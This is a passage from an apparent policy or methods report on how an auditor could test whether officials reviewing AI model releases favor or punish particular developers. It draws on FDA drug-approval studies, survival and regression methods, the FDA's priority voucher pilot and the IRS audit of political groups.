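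The auditor can relax the assumption by estimating separate ratios for different stages of the review. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, used a flexible version of the Cox model to estimate the approval hazard in each month of a drug's review relative to the first month, and found that approvals bunched before the FDA's deadlines. This approach needs many more cases because each month's estimate depends on the approvals in that month.

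The log-normal duration model describes the length of the wait directly:

ln(T) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + σε

T is the review time, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is random variation that follows a bell curve, and σ sets the size of that variation. In this model, exp(β₁) is a time ratio. If B's median wait is 50 days and the ratio is 1.4, A's median wait for a comparable case is 70 days. Readers usually find a time ratio easier to understand than a hazard ratio.

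A log-normal model makes the strong assumption that the approval hazard starts at zero, rises and later declines. Carpenter and colleagues chose it for their study of large drug firms for two reasons. Regulators learn most from waiting at the start of a review, so they seldom approve anything at once. Some drugs never meet the standard, so the approval rate must eventually fall toward zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the true pattern was probably more complicated. The model fits poorly if approvals bunch at a deadline. It also fails for a firm like A, because it multiplies all of a firm's waits by the same factor, while officials handled six of A's cases quickly and froze the other four.

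A good check is to fit several models to the same data. In *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter did this with 843 drug submissions, 523 of them approved, to see whether the FDA approved drugs faster when it had more review staff. It did under every model he reported, but the size of the effect varied. An additional 100 staff members were associated with a median review about 2.5 months shorter under a log-normal model and about six months shorter under a Weibull model, in which the underlying hazard for a given disease can only rise or only fall. If the estimates in a study of AI developers varied that much, an auditor could reasonably say which firm had waited longer but should be very cautious about saying by how much.

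### Withdrawals and refusals

A review can end in refusal or withdrawal as well as approval, the only outcome considered so far. These are competing outcomes, because a case that ends one way can't end another.

Suppose a firm files ten cases, withdraws four on day 30 and wins approval for the other six by day 90. If the auditor treats the withdrawn cases as censored, the Kaplan-Meier curve falls to zero by day 90, as though every case would have been approved. But the cumulative incidence of approval, which is the share of all cases that officials have approved by a given day, is 60 percent on day 90.

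Treating withdrawals as censored means assuming that the withdrawn cases would have done as well as the others. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that researchers cannot test such an assumption, because the outcome needed to test it never occurs. In regulatory review, the assumption is often implausible, because a firm that expects a refusal has a reason to withdraw first.

The auditor can at least bound the error by calculating the result twice, counting withdrawals first as refusals and then as approvals. Among device applications from fiscal 2025, the FDA cleared 3,234 and refused 143, and it reports a clearance rate of 96 percent. But companies withdrew another 229, and the agency deleted 157, which it generally does when a company stops responding, so most of the applications that weren't cleared were never formally refused. Counting all 386 as refusals lowers the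 clearance rate to 86 percent, while counting them as clearances leaves it at 96 percent.

The limits matter more when firms withdraw at different rates, as in this invented example.

| Firm | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Approval rate, withdrawals as refusals | Approval rate, withdrawals as approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 90% |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 80% |

Firm A does worse than Firm B under one assumption and better under the other, so these numbers cannot show which firm officials favored. The range of possible differences is even wider if the firms' withdrawals are interpreted differently. If A's withdrawals were disguised refusals and B's was not, A's approval rate would be 30 points lower than B's. In the opposite case, it would be 20 points higher. If officials had instead approved three of A's cases and refused four, with three withdrawn, A's rate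 would be between 30 and 60 percent, which is below B's entire range. A's rate would then be lower than B's however the withdrawals were interpreted.

The same method works for review times. The auditor gets the lowest possible approval curve by keeping withdrawn cases in the count as never approved, and the highest by treating each as approved on the day the firm withdrew it. If the answer depends on which curve is right, correspondence may help show why firms withdrew. A withdrawal the day after a discouraging call from an official looks like a refusal, while one that follows a canceled product line probably isn't.

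A developer whose cases are approved faster can also end up with a smaller share of them approved. Suppose that each day officials approve 3 percent of A's pending cases and A withdraws another 3 percent, while officials approve 2 percent of B's and B never withdraws. A has the higher approval hazard, but only half of its cases will ever be approved, compared with all of B's. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* explains that the probability of one outcome depends on the hazards of all of them. In drug development, Abrantes-Metz, Adams and Metz found in *Determinants of Pharmaceutical Review, Success and Duration* that drugs under development only in the United States moved through clinical trials faster than drugs under development in several countries, but were less likely to succeed. An auditor should therefore report the share approved alongside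 any measure of speed.

Refusals and withdrawals are not always final. Carpenter and colleagues noted that companies often resubmit drugs that the FDA has called "not approvable", and that the agency later approves many of them. Partly for this reason, they treated unapproved drugs as censored, though they conceded that these drugs differed from the approved ones in ways the method ignores. An auditor can reduce the problem by linking each resubmission to the original case, so that a case approved on resubmission appears as one long review instead of a failure followed by a quick success.

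### Busy offices and broken queues

A firm may wait longer because it filed at a busy time or with a slow office. In fiscal 2025, device companies waited an average of 160 days for a decision from the FDA office that handles eye, breathing, dental and some other devices, and about 109 days for one from the orthopedic office. A company that makes mostly dental equipment would look mistreated next to a maker of artificial hips, even if no official considered who the applicant was.

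Staffing can also change during a review. A case may begin with twelve reviewers available and end with six, so the number on the filing date would be misleading. The auditor can instead divide each review into months and give each month its own row, with that month's staff and caseload. *STATA log file for Time-Varying Covariates (TVC) Duration Model Estimations*, a record from the same body of drug research, does this for the FDA's review staff. But if officials deliberately sent a disfavored firm's cases to an understaffed office, adjusting for staff would remove the effect the auditor wants to find, so it is worth running the comparison both with and without the adjustment.

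A simpler check, which needs no statistical model, is to count for each case how many cases arrived later but got a decision first. The example below uses six invented cases from the same office.

| Case | Order filed | Order decided | Later filings decided first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 | B1, B2 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | None |
| A2 | 3 | 5 | B2, B3 |
| B2 | 4 | 2 | None |
| B3 | 5 | 4 | None |
| A3 | 6 | 6 | None |

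A firm that files early has more later cases that could jump ahead of its own, so the raw count of reversals has to be compared with the number of opportunities. Firm A filed first in five pairs, and B's case was decided earlier in four of them. B filed first in the other four pairs, and A's case was never decided earlier. The four reversals are not independent evidence, because the same few cases appear in several pairs. The auditor can account for this by reassigning the firm labels. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six cases to firm A, and all four reversals hurt A in only one of them, so chance alone would produce this result 5 percent of the time.

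Pending cases are easy to include in this count. If A's application from March is still waiting when officials approve B's from April, B was decided first, however long A's review eventually takes. The auditor leaves out only the pairs in which both cases are pending, because it isn't yet known which will be decided first.

A later application can be decided before an earlier one for innocent reasons. If two reviewers take cases in order, one may spend six weeks on a difficult model while the other finishes three easy ones that arrived later. The date on which a reviewer began work is better evidence of queue-jumping than the decision date, but agencies seldom publish it. Many agencies also have official expedited review. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), from GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the FDA's target times depend partly on whether a drug qualifies for priority review, so a priority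 drug should not be counted as having jumped ahead of a standard one.

First come, first served is not always the rule, either. *Queues in Law* cites the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which required operators to send messages in the order they received them but let government dispatches go first. Under such a law, an auditor can tell which reversals need an explanation. Any rule about the order of AI release reviews would presumably be in the framework that the White House has withheld, so a reversal in those reviews is a reason to ask officials for an explanation but not yet evidence that they broke a rule.

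## Why a neutral regulator may be faster with some firms: evidence from drug approval

Large drug companies tend to get their drugs approved faster than small ones. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) argues that it is often wrong to infer favoritism from this pattern. His mathematical model shows that an agency would tend to approve larger and older firms' products sooner even if all firms had equal political influence and equally good products. The economist George Stigler would have taken the pattern as a sign of favoritism. His theory of regulatory capture holds that established firms bend regulation to keep competitors out, and he advised researchers to infer a regulation's real purpose from its effects. If Carpenter is right, an auditor cannot conclude that officials favor OpenAI just because they answer it faster than a start-up.

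### A cautious agency with no favorites

The agency in Carpenter's model wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. If it approves a dangerous drug, a later recall does not repair its reputation, because everyone can see that it made a mistake. In that sense approval is irreversible. But the agency can't delay forever, because patients and companies complain to politicians when they have to wait.

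During the review, the agency watches for harm in clinical trials. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger, meaning the average number of people it harms per unit of time, and σz(t) is luck, which can make a safe drug look dangerous for a while or a dangerous one look safe. The agency never sees μ directly. It starts with what it knows about drugs in general, whose danger varies around an average with variance s, and revises its estimate as evidence comes in. After a review of length t, its remaining uncertainty about the drug is

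S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

This number falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so an extra week of evidence is worth most near the start.

An official who simply weighed costs against benefits would approve the drug as soon as its estimated danger fell below the benefit of approving it. Carpenter's agency holds out for longer, because more evidence might reveal a danger in time to avoid a mistake it can't undo. In simplified form, it approves the drug when

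estimated danger < δA − value of waiting

A is the political benefit of approval, and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. Multiplying A by δ puts the benefit in the same units as the danger. When the agency knows little about a drug, waiting is valuable, so it approves only drugs that look very safe. As uncertainty falls, the right-hand side rises toward δA, and the agency accepts drugs that look somewhat riskier. It may never approve a drug whose true danger is above δA, even though the model doesn't include formal refusals. So far, the rule does not depend on which firm made the drug.

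### Why familiar firms wait less

Carpenter then lets firms differ in how carefully they make their products. The agency can't observe this directly, but it learns about each firm from the products the firm has already submitted.

A simplified calculation shows how much a track record is worth. Suppose the agency's uncertainty about an unknown firm is a variance of 1, and each submission is a noisy measurement of the firm's carefulness, with a noise variance of 4. After n submissions, the remaining uncertainty is

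1 / (1 + n/4)

It falls to 0.8 after one submission and to 0.25 after twelve.

To turn this into waiting time, suppose that a week of review is as informative as one past submission, and that the agency approves an acceptable product once its uncertainty falls to 0.2. Past submissions and weeks of review must then add up to 16. A firm with one past submission waits 15 weeks and a firm with 12 waits four, although the two are equally careful and the agency holds them to the same standard. The gap would be smaller in practice, because each new product brings some uncertainty that no track record can remove. The first few submissions also reduce uncertainty the most. The first four halve it, while going from 12 to 16 only lowers it from 0.25 to 0.2.

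Carpenter shows that a firm with a slightly worse safety record than average can win approval before an unknown firm that submits an equally safe product with identical trial results. The agency is initially more pessimistic about the familiar firm's product but has less to learn about it. The familiar firm has this advantage only if its record isn't too bad and approval comes early, because in a long review the benefit of familiarity fades faster than the harm from a bad reputation. A very surprising result can also make the agency less sure about a familiar firm.

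### Why the first drug for a disease may be faster

The benefit of approval, A, depends on how many people have the disease, how strongly they and their supporters press for a drug, and what treatments they already have. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing once they have a drug that helps them. If every drug for a disease helps 60 percent of the patients who take it, the first drug satisfies 60 percent of all patients. The second can satisfy only 60 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 24 percent of the total, and the third adds less than 10 percent. The agency therefore gains less from each successive approval and takes longer over it, with the largest drop in benefit between the first drug and the second.

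Carpenter calls this early-entrant protection. It tends to favor large companies, which can more easily afford to enter a new market first. A later drug can still be approved faster if it is a huge improvement, for example if it helps 90 percent of patients when the first helped only 10 percent. AIDS drugs are the standard example of later drugs taking longer. Carpenter and colleagues recount in their study of large drug firms that political pressure eased considerably after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and that arguably better drugs then took longer to get approved, at least until 1992.

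Evidence from medical devices shows the opposite pattern. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* cites Stern's finding that the first device of its kind spent about 34 percent longer in approval than the next one. After the first approval, regulators can publish guidance that helps later applicants. A neutral agency could produce either pattern, so an auditor can't assume that the first firm to file should be the fastest.

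### What studies of the FDA found

*Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) examined FDA reviews from 1990 to 1992. After allowing for differences between the drugs, Olson found that companies got faster reviews if they were less diversified or spent more heavily on research. Olson attributes this to signaling, in which reviewers can't fully observe the quality of an application and so treat the company's characteristics as clues. In Carpenter's account, officials learn from the firm's own past products, whereas signaling could also benefit a firm with a short record if it looked reliable.

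Olson's data covered only three years and only approved drugs. GAO's 1995 report *FDA Review Time for Drugs* covered every application, approved or not, and Carpenter notes that it also found shorter reviews for firms that submitted more applications.

Carpenter and colleagues ran a broader test on 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs that were never approved. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from the largest companies and only 15 percent of those from small ones. In a log-normal duration model, doubling a company's sales was associated with a median review about 2 percent shorter for approved drugs alone (coefficient on log sales −0.0350) and about 5 percent shorter once unapproved drugs were included (−0.0678).

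The researchers then tested how much of the size effect other factors could explain. Accounting for each company's past submissions reduced the sales coefficient by 31 percent, and accounting for mergers as well reduced it by about half. With patient groups, media coverage and order of entry also included, they could explain as much as 70 percent of the large-firm advantage. Companies with about six more past submissions had reviews that were three months shorter.

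Some of that 70 percent of the advantage may still reflect influence, because a company that files often also meets officials often and may hire some of them. The number of past submissions may also reflect skill, since frequent applicants learn what the FDA wants. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that skill is the main reason, because past submissions made more difference for merged companies. A merger creates a company that the FDA has to get to know, but the company usually keeps the staff who deal with the FDA. The researchers concede that this evidence isn't conclusive and suggest testing whether the effect changes with turnover among FDA staff.

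How an agency is run may matter too. A later study by Olson found that the advantage of certain firms had disappeared. Carpenter and colleagues found that the effect of past submissions fell by half after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to fund reviews. They also found that the effect of company size, measured without controlling for past submissions, hardly changed.

### How well the studies measured political influence

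Some of the results fit poorly with the capture theory. Foreign companies, which are not allowed to contribute directly to American campaigns, won approval about two months faster than domestic ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones. Carpenter and colleagues also found no consistent sign that companies that lobbied more got faster approvals.

The lobbying data are the weakest part of their study. Yearly figures did not exist before 1997, so the researchers used each company's 1997 and 1998 spending to represent its influence throughout a period that began in 1979. They had to leave out companies that had closed or lost their identity in a merger before 1997. They defend this approach by noting that lobbying budgets were highly correlated from one year to the next, but that is weak evidence of who had influence 15 years earlier. They also note that drug companies rarely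 lobby for quick approvals and mostly lobby for other things, such as research funding, so total spending is a poor measure of pressure on a particular review.

Cause and effect could also run in the other direction, since a company may lobby because its reviews are slow. The researchers tried to address this with instruments, which are characteristics that predict lobbying but should affect review time only through lobbying. In their fuller models, lobbying was still linked with faster approval when they used an instrument based on the share of a company's drugs in early development. They admit that the FDA might also learn something about the company from this share. Their finding of "no consistent support" for political clout therefore does not establish that clout made no difference.

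An earlier study by Carpenter (2002) looked for political influence from elected officials in the review times of 450 drugs. He found that review times did not vary with the party or ideology of the president, congressional majorities or oversight committees. Reviews were shorter if the disease had a wealthy patient organization or received more media coverage. The lack of a partisan effect is good evidence against partisan control of the FDA's overall pace, but much weaker evidence against favoritism toward particular firms. If a president sped up one company's drug and delayed another's by the same amount, the average review time would not change.

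The largest of these studies, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010), covers 1,080 drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006. Later entrants to a disease market waited longer, and a standard deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months. The size of this effect varied with the characteristics of the disease but not those of the firm, which favors patient pressure over capture as the explanation. However, the study included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. The 2004 study had shown how much leaving out unapproved drugs can distort an estimate. The entry-order effect in that earlier study also disappeared once the researchers allowed for broad categories of disease.

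Jerry Kim's *Arbiter of science* (2012) offers a less flattering explanation, which is the applicant's status. Among 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, those from companies with higher scientific status were approved faster. What appears to be an earlier version, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status*, used 884 applications and measured status by a company's share of patent citations. It found that a drug from a company in the top 15 percent by status spent roughly 200 fewer days in review than one from a company of median status.

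The published version reports that a company's status in unrelated areas of medicine had a stronger effect than its status in the drug's own area. This is hard to explain by what reviewers learn about the product from a company's status, although a general reputation might reflect good laboratory practice. Higher-status companies may also write better applications. The earlier version found little correlation between status and the FDA's priority ratings, but those ratings mostly reflect a drug's medical importance, so the finding doesn't rule out better applications. If reviewers do favor companies for prestige unrelated to the drug, they are treating firms selectively even though nobody has pressured them.

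### What could tell the explanations apart

An advantage for large firms is consistent with all these explanations, so an auditor needs evidence that can distinguish between them. Carpenter proposes checking whether the size advantage shrinks among firms with similar numbers of past submissions, and whether a firm's safety record affects its treatment. The table lists two more checks.

| Check | Officials learn from the firm's record | Officials rely on size or prestige | Officials respond to influence |
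|---|---|---|---|
| Compare firms with equally long records | Size matters little | Larger or more prestigious firms are faster | Better-connected firms are faster |
| The firm's products prove unsafe | Its reviews slow down | They slow down if its prestige falls | Little change |
| Reviewers who know the firm leave | Its reviews slow down | Little change | Little change, unless they were its allies |
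| The firm gains or loses political favor | No change | No change | Its reviews speed up or slow down |

The last check is the most useful for suspected retaliation, because a firm's record and prestige rarely change suddenly. None of the FDA studies described here could use it, because their measures of influence either were fixed for each company or described the whole government.

### The FDA's priority vouchers

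The FDA has since tried openly choosing some drugs for much faster review. Its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher pilot, announced in June 2025, was meant to review these drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. McGovern (2026), drawing partly on Reuters reporting, says in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 22 drugs received vouchers and that the FDA had approved 12 of them by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have.

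To qualify for a voucher, a drug had to serve at least one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, or affordability. Critics suspected that officials were favoring companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. But affordability was a published priority, so a price cut was officially a valid reason for a voucher, and a link between price deals and vouchers would not prove favoritism.

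A better test would compare companies that offered similar price cuts but had different political relationships with the administration. It would need the unsuccessful requests as well as the 22 successful ones. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reported that experts consistently questioned how the FDA awarded the vouchers. Industry groups also asked the agency for more transparency about the program (RAPS, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*).

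The president's priorities influenced some awards. After he signed an executive order in April 2026 on treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and addiction, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies, two developing psilocybin and one developing methylone. A preference for a type of treatment is a policy choice, even if it helps only a few firms. An auditor looking for favoritism would check whether other companies with similar drugs had sought vouchers without getting them.

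The review times are also hard to interpret because companies with vouchers could submit their applications in parts and had more contact with FDA staff, so reviewers may have done some of the work before the complete application arrived. Drugs with vouchers also didn't always go through the special process. Reuters found that the program's council had not vetted two of the most recently approved drugs, and that one of them, a cancer drug, took about as long as breakthrough cancer treatments usually do.

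Comparing only drugs with vouchers would hide any favoritism in deciding who got one. Carpenter and colleagues faced a similar problem with the FDA's older priority ratings. They left the ratings out of their main models because companies and patient groups lobby for them and because the FDA's opinion of a company can affect them. When they analyzed the ratings separately, they found that companies with more past submissions were more likely to get a priority rating, but large companies were not.

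Reuters reported on November 12, 2026, that the FDA had shelved the program, but the Department of Health and Human Services denied this. The agency had awarded no new vouchers since the commissioner who created the program left in May. It also appears to have stopped releasing its refusal letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). If that continues, researchers will again struggle to include refused drugs in their studies.

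### Which AI developers a neutral reviewer would clear faster

A neutral reviewer would probably clear models from established developers faster than those from newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let government testers examine their new models before release, so officials have had time to learn how each company tests its models and fixes problems. A start-up with an equally safe model would have to provide more evidence that it is safe. Familiarity is therefore a plausible answer to a complaint that officials favor OpenAI over a start-up, but a much weaker answer to a complaint that they are punishing Anthropic, whose models they have also been testing for years.

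New information could still explain why officials became slower with a familiar developer. In Carpenter's model, a surprising result can increase an agency's doubts, and the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards may have been such a surprise. The auditor would need to know when officials learned of the problem, how serious it was, and how they responded to similar problems at other developers.

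The effect of order of entry is less clear for AI models. Customers may press hardest for the first model with a valuable new ability, as patients do for the first drug. But that model may also take longer to review because officials have no test ready for it. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, a drug's danger doesn't depend on which other drugs are for sale. But if an AI model with certain hacking abilities is already public, holding back a second one with the same abilities may prevent little additional harm, and a neutral reviewer might reasonably clear it sooner.

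A neutral reviewer should also care whether a developer can withdraw its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did, though officials might still be embarrassed at having cleared it. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so waiting for more evidence is more valuable for open-weight models. If officials start reviewing these models, longer reviews would not by themselves show hostility to their developers.

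To allow for these differences, an auditor would add several columns to the table of cases. The most important is the number of models the developer had already submitted to the same office by the filing date, including those tested voluntarily and those withdrawn. Other columns would cover the results of those earlier tests, known safety failures, the reviewers' experience with the developer, comparable models already on the market, and whether the developer could withdraw the new model. The auditor would also record the size of the review staff, because a developer that files after a hiring drive may look favored.

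Records of lobbying, donations, disputes with officials and officials' investments also need dates, so that the auditor can measure a developer's political position when it filed. Developers also decide how much testing to do before they file. Carpenter and Ting show in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* that this choice alone can make an agency's mistakes differ by firm size. When testing before submission is short, their model predicts that wrongly rejected products will come mostly from smaller firms, so a regulator with no bias against a small developer could still reject its safe AI model.

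Even with all these columns, an auditor of AI reviews could not simply copy the FDA studies, which drew on about 200 companies. Among a handful of AI developers, those with the longest records are also likely to be the largest and best connected, and no statistical model can reliably separate those traits. Following one developer over time may be more informative. Familiarity normally builds slowly, so it would not explain why a developer's reviews suddenly became much longer after a public quarrel if its test results, model type and review staff had all stayed the same.

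## Comparing similar cases and checking for hidden differences

When one developer waits longer than another, an auditor has to work out how much of the gap comes from differences between their applications. The auditor can use matching, which pairs each of one firm's cases with a similar case from another firm, or regression, which uses all the cases at once to estimate how much each difference affects the wait. Either method can mislead if the auditor overlooks something officials had good reason to consider, or adjusts for something that was part of the unfair treatment.

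### Finding cases to compare

Some features have to match exactly, such as the destination country for a chip export license and the version of the rules in force when the case was decided. For features that vary by degree, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the filing date, the auditor can set a maximum difference and choose the closest case within it. The auditor should also check whether each filing was complete, using the agency's published list of required documents, if there is one, instead of relying on officials' word that something was missing. The developer's record with the agency is another legitimate difference between cases, as the drug studies showed.

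In this invented example, all the filings are complete, and the auditor accepts a match only if both firms filed in the same month and the scores are within five points.

| Firm A's model | Score | Filed | Days | Firm B's closest model | Score | Filed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | March | 45 | B1 | 42 | March | 30 |
| A2 | 70 | May | 60 | B2 | 68 | May | 50 |
| A3 | 95 | June | 90 | None | | | |

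Firm B also filed two weak models that took 20 days each. Across all cases, A waited 65 days on average and B waited 30, a gap of 35 days. In the two matched pairs, the gap averaged only 12.5 days. Most of the original gap came from comparing A's strongest model with B's weakest ones. But the 12.5-day average covers only A1 and A2, so it can't show whether 90 days was reasonable for A3, which may be the review that A is complaining about.

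The auditor should choose which cases to pair before looking at the review times, as with unclear cases in the table. Courts have their own tests of similarity, so a good statistical match may not satisfy a judge.

With more cases, the auditor can use a regression such as

review days = β₀ + β₁(firm A) + β₂(score) + β₃(missing documents) + …

Here β₁ is the estimated gap between the firms for cases with the same score and number of missing documents. If some cases are still pending, the same variables can go into a Cox or log-normal model instead.

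### When no case is similar enough

Regression will produce an estimate even if the two firms have no similar cases. Suppose B's models scored 20, 30 and 40 and took 20, 25 and 30 days to approve. A straight line through those points predicts 50 days for a model that scores 80. If A's only model scored 80 and took 70 days, the regression attributes the extra 20 days to the firm. But officials may run a second round of tests on every model that scores above 60, and B's record can't show this because none of its models scored that high.

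Comparing firms requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that the firms have some cases with similar characteristics. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* that without overlap there may be no viable comparison for some cases. An auditor can check for it by listing each firm's range of scores, dates and destinations before running any regression.

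If no other case closely matches the firm's, a partly similar one may still answer a narrower question. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 can help show whether officials reacted consistently to one hacking technique, but not whether the two models were equally dangerous overall. The auditor can also ask independent experts to read the application without the firm's name and decide how they would have handled it. This blind review works better for paperwork than for a famous model, which the experts may recognize. A third option is to compare the firm's treatment before and after a political event. If none of these is possible, the auditor should report the wait and leave open whether it was fair.

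### Adjustments that hide bias

An auditor can go wrong by adjusting for everything in the agency's files, because officials create some of those records themselves and may do so unfairly.

Suppose firms A and B each file 20 models, and five of each firm's models score high on an independent hacking test. Officials label all ten of those models "high risk", but they also put the label on ten of A's low-scoring models. High-risk reviews take 60 days and ordinary ones take 20.

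| Models compared | Firm A's average | Firm B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 days (20 models) | 30 days (20 models) | 20 days |
| High-risk label | 60 days (15) | 60 days (5) | None |
| Ordinary label | 20 days (5) | 20 days (15) | None |
| High test score | 60 days (5) | 60 days (5) | None |
| Low test score | 47 days (15) | 20 days (15) | 27 days |

The gap disappears if the auditor adjusts for the label, because officials used the label to slow A down, but it remains after adjusting for the independent test score and comes entirely from the low-scoring models. Adjusting for the number of rounds of extra questions can also erase evidence of bias, as can subtracting paused days.

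Adjusting for the label can even make the disfavored firm look favored. Suppose instead that high-risk reviews take 70 days for high-scoring models and 50 days for low-scoring ones. A's high-risk models average 57 days and B's average 70, because officials have labeled many of A's low-scoring models high-risk. Police records have a similar flaw, since they often cover only the people officers chose to stop. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, found that an analysis that ignores this selection may severely underestimate the racial disparity in police violence.

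Statisticians call a variable like the label a bad control. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against adjusting for anything determined after the treatment whose effect is being estimated. Here the treatment is the firm's identity, which officials usually know from the day the firm files. The safest controls are therefore facts that officials could not influence, such as outside test results and the documents in the original filing.

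Ignoring the label completely can also mislead, because it may reflect real information, such as the result of a classified test. Caetano and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, analysts can instead use the variable's value from before the event. In a retaliation case, that would be the risk rating officials gave the firm before the quarrel. The old rating is little help, though, if the firm's new model is much more capable than its earlier ones. Caetano and colleagues tested their methods by estimating how losing a job affects earnings. A worker's later occupation is a bad control in that case, because losing a job can push people into worse occupations. Their estimates were about 30 percent smaller than those they got by either controlling for occupation in the usual way or leaving it out.

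*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) examines whom officers frisked for weapons in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. The measured disparity depended heavily on the choice of controls. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. That ratio fell to about 1.2 when the researchers controlled for nearly everything officers had recorded before the frisk, and rose to about 2 when they controlled only for the estimated chance that a person was carrying a weapon. The longer list of controls included items such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but were poor predictors of whether someone had a weapon.

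The largest of the three ratios is not necessarily the best measure of bias. Jung and colleagues also created artificial data in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. Their risk-based method still gave ratios of 1.6 to 1.7, because the simulated officers relied on poor predictors of risk. The regression with all the controls correctly showed that officers treated people with the same recorded behavior alike. The risk-based method therefore detects burdens that risk cannot justify, including those that come from a bad rule applied evenly.

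An AI agency might send extra questions to every developer that has publicly called its own model dangerous, as Anthropic has. An auditor could estimate the gap in treatment with and without adjusting for these statements, and then investigate who wrote the rule and why. The investigation matters because the adjustment can hide discrimination. For example, when lenders refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining, a study that controlled for neighborhood would have found no racial discrimination.

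### How the IRS selected political groups

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave certain political groups extra scrutiny because of their names. Charities seeking tax-exempt status may not take part in election campaigns, while social welfare groups may if campaigning is not their primary activity. Officials therefore had a legitimate reason to look closely at applications that suggested campaigning. But in early 2010 a manager in the Cincinnati office asked a specialist to search for applications from groups linked to the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. The search terms included "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12".

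The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) investigated after members of Congress raised concerns. In *Inappropriate Criteria Were Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review*, TIGTA (2013) found that by June 2011 the criteria also covered groups concerned with government spending, debt or taxes, and groups that criticized how the country was being run. A senior official ordered neutral criteria that summer, but in January 2012 the specialists went back to selecting groups by their policy positions. Their managers did not correct this until May.

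TIGTA reviewed 296 of the applications that the IRS had sent to a special team. By December 17, 2012, officials had approved 108 and denied none, and the applicants had withdrawn 28. The other 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days. The agency's goal of 121 days is a poor benchmark because it also covered simple applications. TIGTA also made a better comparison, with other applications that needed more information from the applicant. Those took an average of 238 days in fiscal 2012, while the open political cases had already been pending for an average of 574 days.

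Even this comparison is imperfect. The 574-day figure would keep rising until officials decided the open cases, but it leaves out the 108 approvals, some of which may have been quicker. The gap is still too large to dismiss, because 158 of the 160 open cases had already taken longer than 238 days.

Much of the delay came from mismanagement. The special team stopped work for 13 months while it waited for guidance from Washington. It also asked unnecessary questions of 98 of the 170 groups it wrote to, and asked 27 groups about their donors. Being sent to the team was enough to delay a group, even if nobody intended a delay.

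The IRS replied that its staff had handled all the team's cases in the same way, whether or not they had selected them by name. About two-thirds of the groups did not have the names staff had looked for. But comparing only the cases that reached the team leaves out the decision about which groups to send there, just as comparing only models with a high-risk label leaves out the decision about which models to label. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that equal treatment at a later stage does not rule out discrimination in the process as a whole.

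TIGTA checked whether the IRS had sent the right applications to the team by rereading files for signs of significant campaign activity, the standard it thought the IRS should have used from the start. It found no such signs in 91 of the 296 applications that had gone to the team. It also sampled social welfare applications that the IRS had not treated as political cases. In these samples, 2 of 94 applications approved with few or no questions should have gone to the team, and so should 14 of 237 that had needed more information. TIGTA estimated from these samples that the IRS had missed about 185 applications.

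Every group in the samples with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in its name had gone to the team, so the 16 missed applications all came from groups with other names. This is the best evidence of selective treatment in the audit, because groups with other names could campaign and still escape scrutiny. But the names did give some indication of campaign activity. In a letter to Congress in June 2013, TIGTA counted 96 groups with these names among those sent to the team. About 18 percent of them (17) showed no sign of significant campaign activity, compared with about 37 percent of the other groups sent to the team.

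### What the first audit left out

TIGTA's 2013 audit covered only the criteria that the IRS said it had used to find political cases between May 2010 and May 2012. TIGTA had not classified any group as liberal or conservative, and it confirmed in a June 2014 letter that it had not assessed whether the IRS treated liberal groups differently. Readers of the audit could still easily have concluded that officials had singled out conservatives.

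Democrats in Congress objected in June 2013, when they learned that "Progressive" had also appeared on the IRS's lists. NPR, in a report carried by WFAE (2013), described conflicting accounts of the audit's scope. A TIGTA spokeswoman had told NPR that the inspector general was asked to examine only the targeting of Tea Party groups, while the inspector general wrote that his office had reviewed all potential political cases. His June letter said that "Progressives" was in a section of the list labeled "Historical" and that auditors had found no evidence that staff used it to select political cases.

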